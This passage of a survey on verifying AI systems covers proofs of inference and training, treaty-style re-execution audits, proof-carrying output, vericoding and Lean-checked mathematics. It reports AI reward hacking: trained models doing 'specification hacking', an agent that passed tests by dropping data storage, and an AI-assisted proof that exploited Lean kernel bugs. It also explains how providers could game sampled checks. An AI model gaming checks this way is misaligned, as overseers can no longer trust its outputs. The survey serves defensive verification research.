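Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71–93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text. Song's main objection is that FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, while companies serve a floating-point version. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and then an honest company cannot prove its answer. Sable has the same problem. On a standard text, its whole-number model chose the same next token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions.

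Sampling can reduce this overhead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. But this method reveals some of the weights and can miss errors outside that path.

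Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and checks the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran. Under the default settings, a provider could fake just under half of the computation and still pass. Seven samples would give a 99% chance of catching a provider who fakes half the computation and has only one try. But Song's system can draw its samples from a hash of the provider's own records, so a dishonest provider can keep changing the records until the samples are favourable. To allow for 2^64 attempts, the system takes 105 samples in each of three categories. Lowering the detection threshold from 50% to 10% raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work.

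### A plan for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed in June 2026 to use zero-knowledge proofs on samples of a frontier training run. Previous analyses had put the overhead of such proofs at around 500,000 times the cost of training. The three researchers estimate an overhead of 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, and think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

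Under one plan, the developer commits to the data, initial weights and training procedure before the run. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and devices on the network independently hash the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks a step and some of its results. The developer reruns the step and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen results are correct and match the earlier hashes.

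Freivalds' test would check the matrix products with less computation, but rounding makes it reject correct products. The prover instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each product. If at least 1% of a product's entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20.

Proving one full step this way would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest ten such proofs, 10,000 proofs of single operations and several hundred of intermediate size. They estimate the total at $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget.

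These checks would find widespread cheating but could miss subtle changes. Suppose each step has 2,000 operations and the developer falsifies one operation in 1% of the steps. Each check of a single operation then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding a falsified one, so 10,000 checks would catch the developer only about 5% of the time.

A limit on total computation is easier to enforce. Each proof adds the step's arithmetic to a running total and confirms that the total is below the declared limit. If a developer secretly trained on twice as much data as declared, half the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks of the inputs would catch this with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this narrower audit to cost only $15,000–25,000.

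Most of these figures are estimates. The researchers measured the overhead of making training repeatable, which was 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs and increased with text length. They did not build the prover, so they assumed its speed and the computation needed for each floating-point operation, and they acknowledge that the assumed speed may be optimistic. The 2–10% estimate also excludes the slowdown from splitting individual layers across GPUs, a common technique for large models. The available repeatable methods for splitting layers reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%, although the researchers believe a custom program could avoid most of that loss.

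The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers list 13 open problems and consider one especially risky: nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a full language model. They want someone to try it first on a million-parameter transformer, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if that failed.

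Hardware errors would complicate enforcement. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent data corruptions in a run of this size. A single corruption looks the same as deliberate tampering, so an auditor could accuse an honest developer, or a dishonest developer could blame the hardware.

### A design for rival governments

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has designed a system for governments that don't trust each other's chips. It relies mainly on re-execution, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they mature.

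Devices called network taps would copy and hash all data that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The government being checked (the prover) would keep the data, and the other government (the verifier) would receive only the hashes. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the prover to enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the prover's data centre.

At least three separate computer systems would then rerun the work, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would release a result only if all of them agreed, and both sides would see exactly what leaves the room. In the simplest case, the result would only confirm that the chosen hashes passed.

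The main parts that both governments must be able to inspect are simple, such as optical splitters, which copy a signal through fused glass fibres. Fast AI chips can do the recomputation even if nobody trusts them. A small trusted computer gives such a chip the inputs but not the prover's declared answer, so the chip cannot simply repeat that answer.

The system does not have to catch every violation. Cankaya assumes that a government that cheats wants to keep it secret, so a modest chance of detection can deter it if the consequences are serious. For example, if a government gains 10 units by cheating and loses 100 if caught, a detection probability above 10% is enough to deter it.

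Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. These are targets for a working draft, not measurements of a finished system. The taps can only record traffic on the links they monitor, so the two governments would need another way to find secret data centres.

### How much is ready

Cankaya argues that engineers could in principle build the system from off-the-shelf parts. Similar taps already record traffic at stock exchanges, and optical splitters are ordinary products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also favour existing chips, because they expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. FlashProve runs on a single commercial GPU, as does SciCheck's re-execution.

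But many parts are unbuilt or untested. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed with such minimal hardware, and engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably on the fastest links. The arrangement of computers that check each other also needs testing against determined attackers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still need an open-hardware tap that can hash more than 400 gigabits per second, and a standard way to match the traffic it captures to the numbers inside the model. Anthropic hopes proofs of inference could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, but Constantin (2026) describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

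Existing hardware can recompute samples of inference or training when the developer cooperates and lets the checker use the real weights and data. It can also produce zero-knowledge proofs for some inference, but this takes a lot of computation. Nobody has yet demonstrated a check of a full frontier training run that both protects the developer's secrets and withstands determined cheating.

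## Checking outputs against a specification

In output checking, an untrusted producer, such as a language model, supplies an answer and evidence that the answer meets a specification. A small trusted checker then accepts or rejects the answer. If the checker is sound, every accepted answer meets the specification, even if a faulty chip corrupted the model's weights or someone trained the model to deceive.

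### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying output

George Necula described this arrangement for programs in a 1997 paper, a year before his thesis on the subject. An operating system may need to run a stranger's program at full speed without letting it damage anything. Proof-carrying code makes this possible in four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory.
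2. The host derives a logical formula from the program's instructions. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The program's author supplies a proof of the formula.
4. The host checks the proof once, then runs the program.

The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether someone altered it in transit. An altered program usually gives a different formula, which the old proof doesn't prove. If the old proof still works, the altered program also satisfies the policy.

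In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and a language model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The name is a play on "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and accept whatever code the model returns.

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from programs to individual answers and call this proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a predicate φ, a yes-or-no test that a computer can always finish. A signed input x and an AI system's output y are φ-compliant if and only if φ(x, y) = 1.

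Suppose the tax is 20% of income above 10,000. Then for an income x and a tax y, φ(x, y) = 1 exactly when y = 0.2 × max(0, x − 10,000). For an income of 30,000, an answer of 4,000 is compliant and an answer of 3,500 is not. But if a taxpayer falsely declares an income of 20,000, a tax of 2,000 is compliant. Avni and colleagues leave the truth of the inputs out of scope, along with free-form prose and whether φ itself is right.

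A checker could evaluate this φ directly, so a proof adds little here. A proof is more useful when φ is slow to evaluate or when somebody may later dispute what happened. Avni and colleagues consider a record for such disputes their main security contribution. Before acting on an answer, the user commits the question, specification, answer, proof, checker version and time to a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and cannot then claim to have relied on a different answer or different rules. The paper demonstrates this for tax calculations, autonomous vehicles and recommendation systems.

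### A specification for sorting

Suppose a model has to write a function that takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and returns them in ascending order as y₁, …, yₘ. The obvious specification is that the result is in order:

yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i with 1 ≤ i < m

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification. With m = 0 there are no neighbouring entries to compare, so the condition holds for every input, and a proof assistant would correctly accept a proof of it. To exclude this function, the specification also has to require that the result is a rearrangement of the input:

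#{i : yᵢ = v} = #{j : xⱼ = v} for every number v

Here # means "the number of", so each value must appear equally often in the input and the result. The two conditions rule out different mistakes. For the input (3, 1, 3), they give these verdicts:

| Result | In order? | Rearrangement of the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| (1, 3) | Yes | No, one 3 is missing |
| (1, 1, 3) | Yes | No, there is one 1 too many and one 3 too few |
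| (3, 1, 3) | No | Yes |
| (1, 3, 3) | Yes | Yes |

The second condition counts copies to rule out results like (1, 1, 3). That list has the right length and contains only numbers from the input, so a looser condition might have accepted it.

For plain numbers, exactly one result satisfies both conditions, but the specification doesn't limit how long the function may take. A function that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order would meet the specification, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. If the list contains customer records sorted by age, the specification must also define how to order customers of the same age.

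A checker can apply the two conditions to each result as it arrives. This catches every wrong result but leaves the user without an answer whenever the function fails. Alternatively, the model can prove that the function meets both conditions for every possible input.

Insertion sort has a short proof of this kind. The function returns an empty list unchanged. Otherwise, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts that number just before the first entry that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. By induction, we can assume that it sorts the rest correctly. After the insertion, everything before the inserted number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, so the list is in order. The insertion also adds one copy of the number and removes nothing, so the output contains each number as many times as the input does. The function is therefore correct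 for lists of every length.

### Tests and AI graders

Most developers check AI-written code with unit tests. These are quick to write but, like all tests on chosen inputs, they are not sound. If the longest list in the tests has 100 numbers, a function that loses the last number of any list longer than 1,000 can still pass.

An AI grader is a language model that reads an answer and judges it. It can assess outputs that have no formal specification, such as essays or advice. But it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, and a persuasive wrong answer can fool it. If that model can try repeatedly, it also has more chances to produce an answer that the grader wrongly accepts.

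*FaithSieve* (2026) combines a grader with a proof assistant to evaluate mathematical proofs written in prose. It splits a proof into small steps and checks some of them in Lean, which replaces part of the grader's judgment with a formal result. That result is strong evidence only if the Lean statement is about the step being checked and means the same thing as the prose. Lean can't confirm either condition, so the combined system is still not sound.

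### How often models succeed

Vericoding benchmarks measure how often a verifier accepts the program and proof that a model writes from a formal specification. In results reported in September 2025 for the largest such benchmark, off-the-shelf language models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny and Verus pass routine logic to automatic solvers, while a Lean proof has to spell out more of the steps.

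In the May 2026 master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan tried to raise such rates in two ways. One was to give a fixed model software for working in Lean that splits a hard proof into smaller goals, passes Lean's error messages back to the model and has it revise failed attempts. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, this raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. Those percentages match 6 and 9 successes out of 13, so the pilot set may have been very small. On VERINA, a larger set of Lean tasks, the software solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Results were weak on tasks from a real cryptography library.

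Tan also trained open-source models to write Dafny, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted a program. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problem, as the function that returns an empty list does. Tan calls this specification hacking. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's messages, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

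The two training results show why a success rate on a vericoding benchmark depends on the quality of its specifications. Every program counted in the 58.1% met its specification, and the verifier worked correctly. A stronger model might find more of these loopholes, so specifications still need to improve even as models do.

These rates probably understate what the best models can do in late 2026. Tan's trained models were much weaker than frontier systems, and Claude's proofs for 123 existing libraries came five months after the thesis. But they do not establish a vericoding success rate, because the programs already existed and the announcement gave no rate for a fixed set of tasks.

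### The record in mathematics

Mathematics suits output checking because a theorem's statement is often far shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Human reviewers can take months to check a long proof. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's theorem in June 1993, reviewers checked it intensively for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

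In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, but the agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared record of how the theorems depended on each other.

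A month later, Axiom Math published a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the resulting proof has about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

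The work also exposed problems in the published proof. Most were small, such as typographical errors and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one of these affected an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so their proof uses a different argument there. This is good evidence that a formal checker can find errors that experts missed for decades.

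OpenAI's release of October 2026 was broader but less uniform. It contained 722 mathematics papers. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, counts 290 with Lean code, which is 40%, though the post also gives the share as "around 45%". In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, with code for the main result.

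By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking prevents mistakes. Since 60% of the papers had no Lean code, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in five.

### The Lean kernel bug and its repair

All these results depend on Lean's kernel, which had the soundness bug that its developers fixed in July 2026. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the bug was found and fixed. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

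The bug concerned how Lean defines data types. A type can have parameters, such as the T in "list of T", which is the type of the list's items. A parameter is called a phantom if none of the data stored in the type uses it. When one type's definition appeared inside another's, the kernel generated a simplified helper type and checked that. Phantom parameters disappeared from the helper type, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for them.

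Only a program that bypassed Lean's normal front end could exploit the bug, so someone suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject invalid definitions without relying on any other part of Lean.

Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where there were already easier ways to cheat. In September, Lean fixed three more soundness bugs that AI testing had found.

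These discoveries matter for output checking because developers may reward an AI system for getting proofs accepted, and exploiting a bug can then be the easiest way to earn that reward. Kumar's disproof got past the independent checker nanoda through a second bug, which had been public for about a week. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

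In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He knows of no case in which one detected a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes to publish a false theorem, so the report doesn't quite refute Paulson's claim about past cases. It is still good evidence that a second checker makes cheating harder, since a cheat would need a bug in both the kernel and the second checker.

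Lean's developers have since verified a checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in some model in set theory. False holds in no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. The kernel checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

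The consistency proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime used to run it. To reduce the risk from bugs in these, the developers had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's compiler too. A single command now checks a project with the official kernel and four others.

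An undiscovered bug in the official kernel could still undermine con-leche's consistency proof, because that kernel checked the proof. De Moura also says the current method of running external kernels does not scale to projects of many millions of lines. The largest AI-written proofs are therefore the hardest to recheck, and they are also the hardest for people to read.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean

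A sound kernel guarantees only that the formal statement is proved. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". Buzzard's post on the Xena blog proposes four questions to ask before relying on a Lean proof, especially one written by AI.

**Does the Lean statement match the informal one?** Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning:

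for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement is false, even though it looks right. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any proof of it. The correct version also requires a, b and c to be positive.

In this example, the mistake makes the theorem impossible to prove, so somebody would notice. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no n would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a useless theorem.

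Checking that a proof compiles can require more computing power than most readers of a paper have. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's Fermat proof, and the check finished only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

**Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes this question and the next from Buzzard's post. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets authors leave gaps in a proof, and they can also add their own axioms. Someone who adds Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. To guard against this, a person gives a tool called Comparator a file with the intended statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the tool checks the AI system's solution against both.

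The code might exploit a bug in the official kernel. Rechecking the proof with several kernels reduces this risk. Comparator alone was not enough in July, because the bug behind the Collatz disproof could be exploited even when people used Comparator.

The Fermat proof does well on these tests. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts check carefully. Buzzard compiled it and concluded that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

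The classification of finite simple groups is also proved as a formal statement, but one that is much harder to read. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, spread through a much larger body of AI-written code called Tau Ceti. People audit Tau Ceti's roadmaps and write its review rules, and AI systems review the code. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family.

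Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. A simpler example is the theorem that every prime below 10 is on the list 2, 3, 5, 7. If someone leaves out the 7 by mistake, the theorem becomes false and nobody can prove it. Similarly, if the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the classification would be false.

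This argument works only for some mistakes. If someone adds 9 to a list of primes, every prime below 10 is still on it. Likewise, a theorem that every finite simple group is on a list would still hold if the list's definition included groups that aren't simple. To rule out such mistakes, someone has to read the definitions or prove further theorems about them, for example that every group on the list is simple.

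Writing a good statement can be a project in itself. Tan notes that experts needed a month to state the key theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier project in Lean. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is still open, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's success at proving theorems but think that formalizing everything as quickly as possible, as some have urged, would probably do lasting damage.

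Software has the same problem: a tax calculator's formal specification may not match the tax law, which is one form of the world-spec gap.

### When the prose and the proof differ

AI systems often publish a mathematical result twice, as a paper for people and as a formal proof for Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that even when the theorem is right, Lean may not have checked the argument written for people, though readers may assume it has.

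Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. When they asked it to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the original proof was still wrong.

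This happens because the system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, but never compares the accepted proof with the prose. It starts with a correct formal statement and uses the prose as a guide, so if there is an error in it, the system can succeed only by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues found real differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Both arguments add up contributions from waves of every frequency. These contributions shrink with the third power of the frequency in the paper and with the fourth in Lean, which takes one more derivative. In a second case, the Lean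 code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method.

Neither difference casts doubt on the main theorem, which Lean has checked. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They say that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, not that its argument is wrong. A mathematician who uses the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere is relying on a claim that the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish.

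Another AI system can help compare the two versions, as ChatGPT did when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to look for differences, but its verdict isn't sound. *AIProver* (2026) points out that translating Lean into prose is easier than the reverse. A Lean proof states every assumption, but a paper may leave some implicit, such as that a set isn't empty. A system that formalizes the paper has to guess these assumptions, and "can guess wrong with no signal that it did". Translating the Lean proof back into prose gives readers something to compare with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would still have to check both the translation and the comparison.

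Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the impossibility results about verifying arbitrary programs, this result applies to methods that must handle every possible input. An author can still write a particular theorem clearly, and a translator can still ask what the author meant.

How much a mismatch between a written proof and its formal version matters depends on what the user needs. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system for people who write proofs in ordinary language. They need to know about errors in their own arguments, so the system would fail them if it silently corrected an error while formalizing the proof. Someone who only needs the theorem can ignore the written proof. Similarly, if a model supplies a verified sorting function with an explanation of how it works, the verification covers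 only the function, and the explanation could still be wrong.

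## The argument that checking outputs and iterating pays off sooner

A sound checker works equally well on a model that nobody understands. Some researchers therefore want to check outputs now, and have the model try again when a check fails, instead of waiting for proofs about the pipeline. None of them sets out the full case in one place, so this is a reconstruction from several authors' reasons:

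1. Checking an output costs less than verifying the system that produced it.
2. Enough valuable outputs have specifications that a computer can check.
3. A failed check gives feedback that improves the next attempt.
4. People can repair the errors that slip through.
5. Proofs of the whole pipeline will not arrive in time.

### Dougherty, de Moura and Tegmark

Dougherty comes closest to holding all five premises. In late 2025, Dougherty renamed a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* and refocused it on "obvious/relatively easy/uncontroversial" work that nobody does by default. Dougherty made the change partly because "guarantee" does not suggest Swiss cheese, the usual image in security for several layers of defence that each have holes.

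Dougherty sees proofs about trained networks, such as Compact Proofs, as a dead end, and would instead confine the AI system inside verified software. The system could affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a human-written specification. Dougherty is most confident about pure functions, which turn an input into a result and do nothing else. Actions that change the outside world are much harder to specify.

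Lean's creator, De Moura, is more optimistic about how much software people can specify. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) proposes to "let AI move fast, but make it prove its work". People would need to trust only a small proof-checking kernel. De Moura also expects engineers to rebuild critical software with proofs, layer by layer, starting with cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, parsers and compilers, but does not list trained weights among these layers.

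Tegmark still favours the 2023 plan to turn what networks learn into verified code. In a November 2025 talk, again titled *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed to "drop the idea" of deploying the most powerful future networks and to deploy only the verified programs they write. This is a form of output checking, because the programs are outputs of the networks.

None of the three defends the premise that people can repair errors afterwards, but some companies already depend on it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a system that StrongDM, a security-software company, announced in February 2026. AI agents write, test and ship the code, and no person reviews it. StrongDM's engineers write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores.

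### What a check costs

Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. De Moura adds that a formal specification protects users even if someone has poisoned the model's training data.

A developer has to verify a model only once, but has to keep checking its outputs for as long as people use it. If a proof about a model cost $100 million and each check cost one cent, the checks would cost more than the proof after 10 billion outputs. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model at any price. Even if they could, it would cover only one set of weights, so the developer would have to pay again for the next model, while the same checker could work for both. If the output is a program, one proof about that program covers every later run.

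The model also has to produce evidence that the checker can use, which often takes more work than the check itself. This is getting easier. According to Tegmark, language models' success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Other outputs have no short evidence. For example, checking that a literature review has missed nothing important requires searching the literature again. The premise therefore holds for programs and theorems, but checking an open-ended answer can take as much work as writing it.

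### Code and mathematics, advice and agents

As a shortcut for writing specifications, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. Suppose a delivery van has to visit 15 stops and return to its depot. A short program can try all 15! (about 1.3 trillion) orders and return the length of the shortest route. It is too slow for daily use, but anyone who programs can see that it is correct. A known method finds the shortest route in about seven million steps (15² × 2^15). An AI system could write this faster program and prove that it always gives the same length as the slow one.

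Companies already verify valuable code. De Moura cites Amazon's verification of the engine behind Cedar, its language for access rules, and Microsoft's work on its cryptographic library, SymCrypt. According to Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026), AI helps construct the SymCrypt proofs, while experts remain responsible for important specifications and assumptions.

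Even for code, a specification of the results can leave out something important, such as running time. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one, character by character, and stops at the first difference. Its answer is always right, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is correct, so an attacker who can measure the time can find the characters one by one. For an eight-character password with 100 possibilities per character, this takes at most 800 guesses instead of 100^8, or 10^16. De Moura gives a similar example from encryption software, and would add a requirement that the running time must not depend on the secret.

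Advice is much harder to check. If someone asks an AI system whether to take a job abroad, a checker can confirm the tax calculation and perhaps that a cited visa rule exists, but not that the advice suits the person. Persuasion is harder still, because a message can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, a sales pitch might list a car's real advantages and leave out its record of brake failures.

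Agents that work for hours or days fall in between. Lorica suggests that a payment system's specification could include rules that money never disappears during a transfer and that nobody pays twice for one transaction. Such rules are precise and useful, but rules about single actions can miss their combined effect. With a limit of $100 per payment, an agent could still spend $100,000 in 1,000 payments. A limit on total spending prevents this, though it doesn't show that the agent bought anything useful.

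Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making an uncaught mistake at each step, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

Vericoding benchmarks supply the specification, so they don't test the hardest part of this problem. Dougherty's newsletter covers VerifyThisBench, in which models must write the specification, the program and the proof from a plain-language description. The best models in the original experiments passed less than 4% of the time. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better, but a higher score would still not show that people agreed with the specifications. Dougherty calls this the elicitation and validation problem and wants someone to fund an organization to work on it.

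### Could verified tools replace general models?

Tegmark's plan depends on the second premise being true for most of what people want from powerful AI. In his example, if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station, engineers would ask him to write it down so they could verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer. Tegmark wants to treat neural networks the same way.

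Engineers can specify what an algorithm that controls a rocket must do, because the rocket has a destination, fuel limits and equations of motion. A company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers or answer angry customers has no comparable specification. A verified tool cannot replace a general model for such work, and the company has a strong commercial reason to deploy the model anyway. Omohundro faced the same objection when he suggested having AI systems write verified controllers for dangerous applications.

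Tegmark conjectures in reply that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract as code grows with the network's intelligence. Cats can't write down anything they know, while people can write down some of what they know. A superintelligent system might be able to write down much more.

The conjecture may be right, but it is about extracting knowledge, not specifying goals. A superintelligent system could perhaps turn everything it knows about negotiation into readable code. People would still have to decide what the code should achieve and which tactics it may use. Replacing networks with verified tools therefore looks feasible for engineering and scientific software. For general assistants, it would mean giving up many of the uses that make them valuable, which is a decision for companies and governments.

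### What a failed check can teach

When a Lean proof fails, Lean can show what remains to be proved, which assumptions are available and what changed after each step. De Moura argues that this helps an AI system far more than a solver that returns only pass or fail. Published success rates don't clearly support his claim. In the 2025 vericoding tests, models did much better in Dafny, which relies on automatic solvers, than in Lean. But those results don't establish which kind of feedback helps AI more, because the tasks differed between languages and a solver does part of the work that a Lean user has to do.

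A better example comes from lean-zip, a data-compression program that an AI agent wrote in Lean under the direction of Kim Morrison. The main theorem covers inputs smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

AI agents then tried to make the program faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after every change. If the proof broke, the agents had to repair it before keeping the change. In one benchmark that Lorica cites, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds. Some other programs were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

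Besides the theorem, the agents needed benchmarks to measure speed and size, because a "compressor" that wraps the data in the right format without shrinking it also returns the original data.

The main weakness of the premise about feedback is that a failed check shows the model only how it violated the specification. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed every test, so no failed test could have corrected the agent. More attempts would have made the database faster still, but it would not have stored the data.

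### The arithmetic of iteration

How far retrying helps depends mostly on the checker. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each independent try. The checker always accepts right answers, and it accepts wrong ones with probability f. On each try, the probability of an accepted right answer is p, and the probability of an accepted wrong answer is (1−p)f. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

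(1−p)f / (p + (1−p)f)

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones (f = 1%). If the model is right 10% of the time (p = 10%), then in 1,000 tries the checker accepts 100 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so about 8% of accepted answers are wrong. If p is 1%, it accepts 10 right answers and 9.9 wrong ones on average, so about 50% are wrong. The checker rejects 99% of wrong answers in both cases, but the weaker model produces many more wrong answers for each right one.

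A sound checker never accepts an answer that violates the specification (f = 0), however weak the model is. A model that succeeds on 1% of tries (p = 1%) needs 100 tries on average to succeed once, and 299 tries give it a 95% chance of at least one success. The extra tries can be worth the computation. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found many problems that the model solved only rarely. Taking the most common answer fails on such problems, but a sound checker would find the rare correct one.

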